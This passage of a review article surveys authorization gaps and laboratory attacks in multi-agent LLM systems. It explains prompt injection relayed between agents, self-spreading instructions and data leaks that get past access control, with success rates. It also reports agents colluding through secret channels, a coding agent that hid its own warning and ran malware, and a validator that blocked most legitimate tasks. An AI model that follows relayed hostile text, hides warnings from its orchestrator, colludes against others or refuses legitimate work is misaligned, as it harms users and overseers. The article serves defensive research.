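The paper's ratings rest on different kinds of evidence. The rating for LangGraph comes from running it with a script in place of the language model, and the toolkit carried out tool calls outside the agent's task. The ratings for CrewAI and AutoGen come from inspecting the code that runs tools, the rating for MCP comes from reading its specification, and those for token exchange and macaroons also come from reading. As the paper points out, none of the toolkits claims to be an authorization system and all leave authorization checks to the developer, so their poor results are less damning than they look. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which the paper cites,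 found that LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit do not, by default, recheck a model's tool call against the actual values in it, such as the amount of a payment.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a basic system in which every agent received the same broad credential and the model decided how to use it. All four of their attacks on it succeeded. This result was almost certain because the system had none of the eight protections, so it adds little to the inspection of real toolkits.

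The paper rates MCP twice, once for what it provides by default and once for what it can provide, so MCP has two possible ratings in three rows. The ratings for R7 are compatible, since a developer might add a record that the protocol does not supply. The ratings for R5 and R6 conflict, because the paper lists both requirements as partially covered by default but also as outside what the standard can provide.

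Some of the other ratings look generous. MCP gets full marks for short-lived credentials, but its specification only recommends them, in a procedure that is optional. Token exchange gets full marks for R1, which calls for cryptographic proof at every hop, although its "act" claim is just a list of names written by the authorization server. Dantuluri and Sundi say the ratings reflect their own reading, and they invite readers to challenge individual cells.

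Their broader conclusion, that no standard they examined meets all eight requirements, doesn't depend on those cells. They also found no standard way to combine the existing pieces so that each hand-off produces a short-lived token that is narrower in scope than the last, tied to the sub-agent that receives it, and checked by software outside the model. They built and tested their own system that does this.

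Reading specifications can show that a rule is missing, so a developer could follow a standard exactly and still lose the owner's limits. It can't show that any particular office has lost them, because the developer may have added her own checks. It also can't show that working systems have the protections a specification requires. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Desk reviews also go out of date quickly. This one covers LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, and a later release of any of them could change the entries in its column.

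### Drafts that would extend the record

Several engineers have proposed fixes through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. Most are individual drafts, not agreed standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after about six months unless someone renews it.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in the "act" claim. The claim records who acted but not the limits that applied at each hop, and the authorization server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. The paper proposes a companion claim, "delegation_chain", an ordered list of delegation records. If one of those records contained the surveying firm's read-only limit, the bank could check a payment request against it.

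*OAuth Actor Receipts* (McGuinness) addresses delegation chains that pass through several organisations. The service at the end of the chain can see the list of actors, but it has to trust the latest token issuer to have copied the list faithfully. The draft proposes adding separately signed evidence for the earlier hops so that the service can check them itself. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to describe actors in several kinds of token that currently have no common format for doing so.

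A fuller delegation record reveals more about a company's internal workings to everyone further down the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six versions of a verifiable chain, including full disclosure, disclosure of a subset, and disclosure of the actor alone. A bank that receives only the actor's identity learns less about the company but has less information to check.

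IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), another individual draft, limits which resources and operations a whole group of agents may use and how many times. No member's permissions may be broader than the group's. This would help when two individually safe agents leak files through a shared folder, because somebody would have to decide what the group may do as a whole. But staying within the group's limit is a weaker condition than attenuation, because a member that may only read could still pass a task to a member that may make payments, as long as the group has permission for both.

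By the spring, a draft on carrying identity and authorization information from one organisation's systems to another's was further along than these. It comes from the OAuth working group rather than individuals, and the IETF (2026) invited final comments until 11 May.

### Would a verified chain be enough?

Most of these drafts assume that a service will make better decisions if it can verify who is in the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* makes a good argument for this, which is that a system with perfect rules will still authorise the wrong party if it applies them to a forged or stolen credential.

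Surapani and colleagues hold that knowing which agent sent a request is necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't establish that the agent may do this particular thing for this particular person. They recommend keeping one map of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it can go. An inbox belongs on both, since an agent may have permission to read it and the messages inside may contain a stranger's instructions. A service should check both that the authority exists and that the content behind the request was allowed to trigger its use. A signed list of actors improves only the map of authority.

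In the early payment at the surveying firm, for example, the e-mail agent left a note but delegated nothing, so the delegation chain consists of only the owner and the bookkeeping agent. Every signature on the chain would be valid, but it would not record the note or the agent that wrote it.

Like David C, *Delegation Without Trust* answers this by limiting what a misled model can do. If the bookkeeping agent's token covers only bills that match an order, the bank will refuse any other payment, whatever the agent has read. This is a strong argument for narrow permissions, but adding more names to the token would not have the same effect. Narrow permissions, like the intersection rule, also fail to stop a harmful payment that falls within them, such as a genuine bill paid three weeks early. To stop that, the bank would need to know why the agent acted, and none of the tokens described here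 contains that information.

Verified identities are more useful after the money has been sent. The owner could see that the bookkeeping agent made the payment and suspend only that agent, but she would still have to search the folder to find out why it paid.

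## Laboratory attacks that pass from agent to agent

The surveying firm's bookkeeping agent paid a bill early because of a note from another agent. Researchers have staged many similar hand-offs in the laboratory, in which one agent reads an outsider's text and a second agent acts on it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tried to get groups of agents to run a program that would give an outsider control of the user's computer. The outsider could only write a web page or file that the agents might read.

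The attack depends on how an orchestrator decides which agent to use next. A sub-agent returns the content it has found and reports on its progress, such as error messages. The orchestrator uses these reports to change its plan when a step fails, which is much of what makes such a system useful. But content and reports both arrive as text. If a web page contains wording that resembles a report, the browsing agent may pass it on, and the orchestrator may mistake it for the browsing agent's own account of what has to happen next. In these experiments, the next step was to call the agent that runs programs. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking and treat it as a case of Hardy's confused deputy.

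The researchers tested three free toolkits for building groups of agents, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with settings close to the defaults. Four models from 2024 ran the agents, though CrewAI worked only with the two from OpenAI. They tried three versions of the hostile text and two wordings of the user's request, with 10 runs of each combination, or about 60 runs for each figure below. They altered the agent that runs programs so that it recorded the attempt and stopped, and counted each recorded attempt as a successful attack. The table gives the success rates for hostile text on a web page.

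| Toolkit and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% for the five rows. However, its AutoGen averages for web pages match its per-model results for local files, and vice versa, so the two sets seem to be swapped. Averaging the rows above gives about 49% to 77%. Other ways of delivering the text through a web page worked less often, in roughly 20% to 35% of AutoGen runs.

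The Round-Robin row does not quite fit the idea that the attack works by steering the orchestrator's choice of agent. Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order, yet its rates are among the highest. The agent that runs programs gets its turn anyway, and it can see part of what the other agents have written. Hostile text can therefore reach a powerful agent through a shared message history as well as by steering the orchestrator's choice.

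### Refused from a user, accepted from a colleague

Triedman and colleagues also had a user ask for the malicious program directly. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it; its other runs ended in errors or a different action. GPT-4o mini refused 86% of the time and ran it 6% of the time. When the same request came through a web page and a sub-agent, these two models ran the program in 43% to 100% of runs, depending on the toolkit. The Gemini models never refused outright and ran the program in about 40% of direct requests, so the difference between direct and indirect requests is much smaller for them.

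A model may do something for another agent that it refuses to do for a user. A direct request to open a computer to a stranger looks harmful, but in a sub-agent's report the same action looks like the next step in a job the user has already asked for, and no agent has to evaluate the job as a whole. An agent that detects the danger may not pass the warning on. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but it reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, so the file-reading agent wrote its own malicious program, and the agent that runs programs ran it despite a comment in the code that nobody should.

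The user named the malicious action while the report disguised it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the wording. Three older prompt injection texts also arrived through content the agents read but succeeded in at most 1% of runs, which suggests that the disguise mattered a good deal.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An outsider's instruction can spread further if it tells the agent that reads it to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early demonstration, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent in a chain read e-mails, PDFs or web pages, and later agents summarised and edited its output. For scams, malicious links and manipulated content, the tests combined 120 user requests with three kinds of hostile text. An attack counted as a success if the last agent gave the user the harmful output without revealing the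 instruction. Triedman and colleagues put the success rate with GPT-4o at over 80%.

When all the agents could read the whole message history, the self-copying attack succeeded 14% more often than the non-copying one on GPT-4o and 209% more often on GPT-3.5. For data theft, which required at least three agents to cooperate, the non-copying attack did slightly better as the number of agents grew, perhaps because copying the instruction gave each agent one more thing to get wrong. When each agent could see only part of the history, success fell by about 20%, and the non-copying attack rarely got past two agents. A single agent that ignored the instruction was then enough to stop the attack from spreading.

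GPT-4o was easier to attack overall than GPT-3.5, although it was also better at recognising an attack. When a self-copying attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the instruction in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model made an error or did nothing. Lee and Tiwari conclude that a stronger model is not necessarily safer, because it carries out an attacker's plan more competently once it has accepted it.

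They also simulated towns of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. In each town, one agent started with the instruction. Each agent had one partner per turn, so the number with the instruction could at most double each turn, and growth slowed once many pairs consisted of two agents that already had it. The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in about 5 turns and all 50 in the largest in about 11. But it spread like this only if it also manipulated how agents ranked their memories, and otherwise it soon died out.

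Later work has moved from simulated towns to working software. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports instructions that spread themselves across an agent ecosystem, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports them spreading between different agent toolkits without human action. The second paper also argues that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one. An agent may follow instructions in what it reads, whereas for ordinary programs writing is usually the greater danger.

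### A database with working access control

Access control is an obvious safeguard against such attacks, and Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) included it in their test in *OMNI-LEAK*. An orchestrator answered staff questions using two sub-agents, one that searched a personnel database and one that sent e-mail. The database had a public table and a private table of social security numbers. If the person asking lacked the right privileges, the database agent could neither read the private table nor find out that it existed.

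The attacker had no such privileges, so asking directly would have failed. Instead, Naik and colleagues placed an instruction in the public table, where the database agent would find it while answering a privileged user's harmless question. They counted an attack as successful only if the private numbers reached the attacker's e-mail address. They tested each of five models in 3,000 runs, using three database sizes, 10 hostile texts, and attackers who did or did not know the database's layout.

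GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 runs, depending on the database and what the attacker knew. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once in 9 to 20 runs, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. o4-mini leaked them once in all 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Hiding the database's layout from the attacker reduced leaks only slightly.

The access control worked as designed. It stopped the attacker from reading the private table and let the database agent read it only on behalf of someone with a right to see it. By Siu and colleagues' formal definition, this is not a confused deputy, because the pair (user, target) is in R. The rule checked which user's session the query ran in but could not check who had originated the query.

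### What a relay removes

These attacks share a mechanism. An outsider puts an instruction in a web page, file or database record, and the first agent to read it has some chance of detecting that it came from outside. Each time an agent passes the instruction on in its own words, the next agent receives it from a sender whose answers it is supposed to use, with nothing to show that part of the message came from an outsider.

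Naik and colleagues came close to measuring this effect by giving the orchestrator and its sub-agents different models. They used GPT-4.1 mini, the most vulnerable model in their test, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant.

| Orchestrator | Both sub-agents | Runs per successful leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6 to 16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two settings, no leaks in the other four |
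| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

When Claude Sonnet 4 filled every role, it never leaked the numbers and often identified the hostile text as suspicious. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini worked under it, it took part in a leak about once every 6 to 16 runs. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase of the instruction obscured its purpose, so the orchestrator saw no direct sign of an attack.

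Changing the database agent also changes which model decides whether to fetch the private numbers, so paraphrasing can't account for the whole difference. But only the orchestrator could pass the numbers to the e-mail agent, and it did. If one model is careful and the other careless, it would be better to have the careful one read outside text than to make it the orchestrator.

Adding an orchestrator can make an attack more or less likely to succeed, depending on the model. Naik and colleagues compared a database agent working alone with one working under an orchestrator. Neither setup could send e-mail, so the attack used hostile text to get the private numbers copied into the public table. With GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded about once in 167 to 250 runs when the agent worked alone and once in 42 to 63 under an orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 4, it never succeeded against the lone agent,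 but under an orchestrator it succeeded once in 78 runs with the smallest database and about once in 500 with the larger ones. The model's perfect record therefore holds only for the e-mail version of the attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate fell slightly under an orchestrator, from once in 23 to 39 runs to once in 24 to 62. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave in a group.

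### Private data in ordinary messages

Relays can also give the next agent more information than it needs, even without an attacker. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave agents 1,000 tasks in health care, finance, law and company administration. A typical task came with 29 private facts, of which the agents needed three. To book an appointment, for example, an agent needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The test counted a leak whenever an unnecessary fact appeared where it didn't belong.

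Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,979 usable records between October 2025 and January 2026. When one agent worked alone, 43.2% of its final answers contained a leak. With a coordinator and a worker, the figure fell to 27.2%, but 68.8% of runs leaked private facts in messages between the two agents and 46.7% leaked them into shared memory. In 41.7% of runs, the leak appeared only in the messages or memory, so checking only the final answers would have missed it.

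Much of the "leaked" data only moved from one agent to another inside the same system. This becomes a breach when an outsider can read the messages or the second agent can send them elsewhere. The toolkits that El Yagoubi and colleagues examined had no default controls on what one agent could send another, so the study did not test access control between agents.

Attacks hardly changed how often the messages leaked, which was in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one. The absence of attacks therefore cannot explain the lower rate, 28% to 35%, in a smaller test of four toolkits, although the paper says it does. The paper's overall attack success rate of 79.9% is also hard to use, because it counts any leak during an attacked run, including one that would have happened without the attack.

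In those tasks the extra facts served no purpose. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) studied the harder case in which revealing something private might help. Each of its 200 negotiations involved three to seven agents that represented different parties and exchanged messages and proposals for up to 10 rounds. One agent might know, for instance, that its investors would pull out after two years. Revealing this would explain why it wanted a quick deal but would also weaken its position.

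The table gives the share of private information that each model's agents revealed to the others, as judged by GPT-5.

| Model | Not told what was private | Told what to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-5 disclosed 35.1% of the information it was explicitly told to keep secret, but the results table gives 25.0%. Most of this disclosure was hinting, and GPT-5 fully revealed only 5.0% of the information. Access control could not have helped, because each agent needed its own side's private information to negotiate. The only protection was a sentence in each agent's instructions, which cut disclosure by 4 to 10 percentage points.

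### Second agents that refuse

An agent that reviews another's work sometimes stops an attack. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of agents running on Gemma 4, an open model. A Researcher read documents, a Validator decided whether to approve an action, and an Executor carried it out on a database of e-mail records. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three different random seeds.

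In one attack, a document that the Researcher retrieved contained a false claim that the action already had approval. Similar relays worked well in the earlier studies, but here the Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, and no unsafe action took place even with every other check switched off.

The Validator also blocked 59% of the legitimate tasks in those runs, because it treated the false approval as suspicious whatever the task was. Safin and colleagues acknowledge that its perfect score reflects this blanket suspicion, and that the false claim was conspicuous. A subtler claim might have succeeded more often. The sample was also small, since the three seeds repeated the same 24 unsafe tasks. A model with a true failure rate of 12% would still complete 24 independent tasks without a failure about one time in twenty.

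Their other attack succeeded every time. The team replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval without calling a language model, so the result shows that an Executor with no checks of its own will act on any approval it finds in the shared record. It does not measure how often a false approval would fool a model.

Other studies contain partial exceptions of the same kind. In Naik and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 mini was a fairly safe orchestrator when Claude Sonnet 4 read the database. In Triedman and colleagues' tests, MetaGPT rarely ran the program when the hostile text was in a local file, though it did so in 90% of GPT-4o runs when the text was on a web page. These exceptions aren't a dependable defence, but they show that success at the first step of an attack doesn't guarantee success at the second.

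### Newer models and real offices

Results from newer models are mixed. GPT-4o, from 2024, ran the malicious program in most of Triedman and colleagues' web-page runs, while the 2025 models in the database test leaked in between none and a quarter of their runs. In the negotiations, GPT-5 revealed 57% as much as GPT-4 when neither had instructions about secrecy, and 45% as much when both did. These differences suggest some progress, but reasoning models were not consistently safer in the database test, where o4-mini almost never leaked and Gemini 2.5 Flash often did. *DelegateGuard* reports that two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 injected cases, before a separate check blocked them. Each study used its own attacks and definition of success, so the numbers do not form a trend. Gemma 4 is the only model named in these experiments that is newer than 2025.

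Nor do the rates carry over to an office. Suppose staff make N requests a day, a share r of them bring a hostile text before an agent with enough access to do harm, and a share p of those attacks succeed. The expected number of successful attacks per day is then

N × r × p

These experiments measure p. The researchers supply the hostile text, so r is 1 in every attacked run. Naik and colleagues warn that a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak a 100-person company's data within five days. That is right if each employee makes one request a day and every request reads the hostile text (100 × 1 × 1/500 = 0.2 leaks a day, or one every five days). If only one request in 50 reads it, the expected time to a leak is 250 days, and if nobody has planted hostile text, this attack can't leak anything.

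The laboratory value of p can also be too low. Naik and colleagues averaged over 10 hostile texts, but a real attacker could use the best one. Against GPT-4.1, one of the 10 succeeded about once in 10 to 17 runs even when the attacker didn't know the database's layout, while three others together succeeded only once in 450 runs.

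## Laboratory studies of collusion

In the attacks described so far, an outsider supplied the harmful instruction, but agents can also collude on their own. The surveying firm's bookkeeping and purchasing agents did so when each approved whatever the other submitted. Researchers must define collusion before they can count cases of it, and their definitions differ.

### Who has to gain, and who has to lose

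Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). It compares the agents' usual behaviour, π, with some alternative, π′. Write Uᵏ(π) for the total reward that agent k can expect under π. The alternative is weakly collusive if it has at least two colluders and at least one victim, no agent is both, and these two conditions hold:

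Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j

Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i

Strong collusion also requires both patterns of behaviour to be Nash equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate this definition but test only the weak form, since language models need not play equilibria. The definition doesn't mention intent or secrecy. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that it still relies on intent, because it assumes that each agent's incentives are known exactly. An agent whose task is written in English has no numerical payoff that would specify its incentives.

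*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party", which doesn't require the colluders to gain. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a coalition coordinating to steer a team away from its joint objective, whether or not the coalition acts secretly or profits. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) has a stricter definition, which requires secrecy, a departure from the designer's rules, and a gain at others' expense.

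The auction that Agrawal and colleagues ran shows how these definitions can disagree. Sellers who could message one another asked for higher prices than sellers who couldn't, but they made less money, $451 per session on average against $613. They had cooperated out of the buyers' sight and the buyers paid more per trade, so this is collusion in Agrawal and colleagues' sense. It isn't collusion in Foxabbott and colleagues' sense, because the sellers lost by it. Nakamura and colleagues' definition can't settle the matter until somebody names a joint objective, which rivals in a market don't have. (The ranges of uncertainty around the two profit figures overlap, so the loss may be due to chance, but the definitions would disagree about any cartel that priced itself out of sales.)

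### Regret, with three agents and three jobs

Nakamura and colleagues avoid that difficulty by giving a team one explicit objective. They state each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, which consists of a set of agents, the choices each one controls, the options for each choice, and a formula that scores any complete set of choices. Each agent knows only part of what matters and has to learn the rest from messages. The researchers know the whole formula, so they can work out the best possible score and compare it with what the team achieved. The shortfall is called regret:

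regret = F(x*) − F(x)

Here F is the scoring formula, x* is the best set of choices and x is the set the agents made.

Suppose agents A, B and C each have to take one of three jobs in an office. The table shows the points each agent would earn for the team.

| Agent | Draw map | Check invoices | Sort archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Agents that pick the same job lose 5 points each. The best plan is for A to sort the archive, B to check the invoices and C to draw the map, which scores 6 + 7 + 9 = 22. If A and B privately agree that A will draw the map, C finds that job taken and sorts the archive instead. The team then scores 8 + 7 + 1 = 16, so its regret is 6. A and B have raised their combined score from 13 to 15, and C's score has dropped from 9 to 1.

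Team regret doesn't show who bore the loss, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret. This is the most the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned. A and B could not have earned more this way, so their regret is 0. C could also have drawn the map, earning 9 − 5 = 4 instead of 1, so its regret is 3. The coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it. Here it is 3 − 0 = 3, and under the best plan it would be 0.

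An agent may also care about both the team and the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

(1 − λ) × team's score + λ × coalition's score

In the example, the best plan is worth 22 − 9λ to A and B, and their private plan is worth 16 − λ, so they prefer the private plan only if λ is above 0.75. An auditor can use λ to describe how strongly a prompt or a persuasive message has pulled an agent towards the coalition, though the models don't calculate it.

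Regret cannot identify collusion by itself. If A had taken the map because it misread a message from C, the team's regret would still be 6. The formula in *Colosseum* counts any sufficiently large shortfall as collusion, although the surrounding text also requires the agents to have coordinated. The experiments therefore also compare each team with a control group and examine the messages.

### Nineteen models and a private channel

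The agents in these experiments take turns posting messages to plan, then commit to their choices. In one environment, they act as software engineers with different skills who claim tickets from a shared list. In another, they run hospital departments and schedule patients over a week, while a separate agent distributes scarce supplies. In the third, they schedule meetings.

The main experiment tested 19 models, each from 10 random starting conditions. In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In a second set of runs, Nakamura and colleagues also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described in the same neutral terms as the public one, and left the instructions unchanged. In a third set, they told the two agents to maximise their combined reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

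| Change from the control runs | Private channel, no hint | Private channel, told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper's abstract concludes from the no-hint column that most models have a propensity to collude. But that majority is 11 of 19 models, and 19 tosses of a fair coin would give 11 or more heads about a third of the time. In the proper test, which is in an appendix, the private channel raised the message score by an average of 0.51 points across all the models (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect any effect on what the agents did. The main text describes collusion without a hint as mostly hidden, meaning visible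 in actions but not in messages, whereas the appendix results show an effect only in the messages.

Even the change in messages could be innocent. In the paper's no-hint example, one agent tells its partner that it is taking a high-priority job that suits its skills, and suggests that the partner take something else so that they don't duplicate work, which is what the joint task calls for. Three people who rated 36 transcripts ranked them much as the judge did, but a score of 2 on the judge's main scale still means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra place to talk.

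GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. When the researchers reran it with 50 starting conditions, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it scored high in the first round, so a second high score is less surprising, and they call the result exploratory.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

Agents told to collude often discussed it without managing it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A pair of Kimi K2 agents talked about favouring each other but gained little, even when the researchers let them choose first, because they passed over better options. A plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward worked better than longer instructions that urged deception. Across the 19 models, how collusive the messages looked did not correlate significantly with how much the coalition gained, whether or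 not the agents were told to collude. Someone who read only the messages would therefore raise false alarms about some pairs and miss collusion in others.

What a coalition controlled mattered more. In the hospital, coalitions that included the supplies agent generally achieved the goals they were given. When told to damage the hospital's performance regardless of the harm to themselves, they raised its normalised regret from the usual 0.04 to 0.09 range to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful actions and did less harm or gained less. Nakamura and colleagues count the sabotage as collusion, but Foxabbott and colleagues' definition excludes it because the saboteurs lose too.

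The evidence that colluders can persuade other agents to make worse choices is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper tested three persuasion tactics with three models and three communication layouts, and reports that at least one tactic helped the colluders in eight of the nine combinations of model and layout. If each tactic were as likely to hurt as to help, at least one would still help in about eight of the nine combinations (1 − ½³ = 7/8). Persuasion lowered the colluders' regret in 13 of the 27 averages in the paper's results.

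### Offering agents an unfair advantage

*Colosseum* gave two agents a channel. Zeng and Rudzicz asked whether agents would accept one if free to decline. Their agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also briefly freeze one another.

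An agent was offered one of two tools, a private channel or a secret strategic hint, to share with a partner of its choice. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

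Both of those models changed their answers when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. When the offer instead raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%. Zeng and Rudzicz found that the answers of four newer models also depended on the wording. Each figure below is based on 50 offers.

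| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

They conclude that a model that refuses an offer labelled unfair may still accept the same thing without the label. This is correct, but accepting the neutral offer isn't obviously wrong. An agent in a card game could reasonably assume that a private channel offered by the game's designer is part of the rules. When the offer no longer named the designer as its source, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 100% to 0%, though most models didn't change. General agreeableness doesn't explain the results either, since the two models that had refused accepted harmless tools under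 the same neutral wording at most 37% of the time.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested how four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, used the tools. In Liar's Bar, the hints were instructions for partners not to challenge each other, so agents that followed them showed little more than that they obey instructions. The results from the channel are more informative because the agents wrote their own messages. They agreed not to challenge each other in 73.7% of 1,869 messages and shared their hands in 79.6%. The colluders' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80. The other players' scores fell from 3.89 to 3.06, which makes this weak collusion as Foxabbott and colleagues define it.

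Some of the colluders' gain may come from better play rather than collusion. A player earns 2 points for challenging a bluff, loses 1 for challenging an honest play, and earns 2 for letting an honest play pass. If 44% of plays are bluffs, as the colluders' own were before they had the channel, a player who always challenges earns an average of 0.44 × 2 − 0.56 × 1 = 0.32 points per decision, while one who never challenges earns 0.56 × 2 = 1.12. These agents had been challenging almost everything, so they would have gained by challenging less even without an ally.

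In Cleanup, the colluders kept collecting apples while the other two players almost stopped cleaning and freezing. An equality index, where 1 means everyone has the same score, ended at 0.937 without a tool, 0.670 with the channel and 0.786 with the hint.

### Sellers in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices at the same time, and a trade occurs when a bid reaches an ask. Agrawal and colleagues had five buyer agents and five seller agents trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers used the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. They told every agent to maximize its company's profit. The sellers discussed below ran on GPT-4.1.

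| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't message one another | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can message | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, under pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with a regulator watching | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

With messaging, the sellers' asking prices stayed above $90 and moved closer together. A model that read their private reasoning also scored them higher for coordination. The effect on trades is less clear, because messaging brought the average price only to about the competitive level and the two confidence intervals overlap. The sellers also seem to have sold less. Dividing profit by the margin over $80 gives roughly 43 trades per session with messaging and 79 without, and each lost trade cost the buyers and sellers a combined $20.

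Pressure had the largest effect on price. But the chief executive's message said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's closed trades and threatened to decommission any agent with poor margins. An agent with those instructions should hold out for a high price and accept fewer sales, whatever the other sellers do. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that the sellers may have kept prices up without colluding.

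### Agents that were asked to cooperate

Agents can fail to cooperate even when asked to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents that shared a forum and a code repository and had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, but the models failed to work together in different ways.

A swarm of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and a swarm of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980. Both swarms merged few of their changes, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms merged most of their changes, mainly because agents within each swarm stayed out of one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive,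 made little difference.

Agents cooperated more easily when they could divide the work. Anthropic gave a swarm of 45 agents a forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's finds were outside the directories the separate agents had to search. Excluding those, Anthropic considers the number of flaws found per token comparable. Groups were worse at pooling information. When each of four agents held part of the evidence for a decision, groups using most of the models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time.

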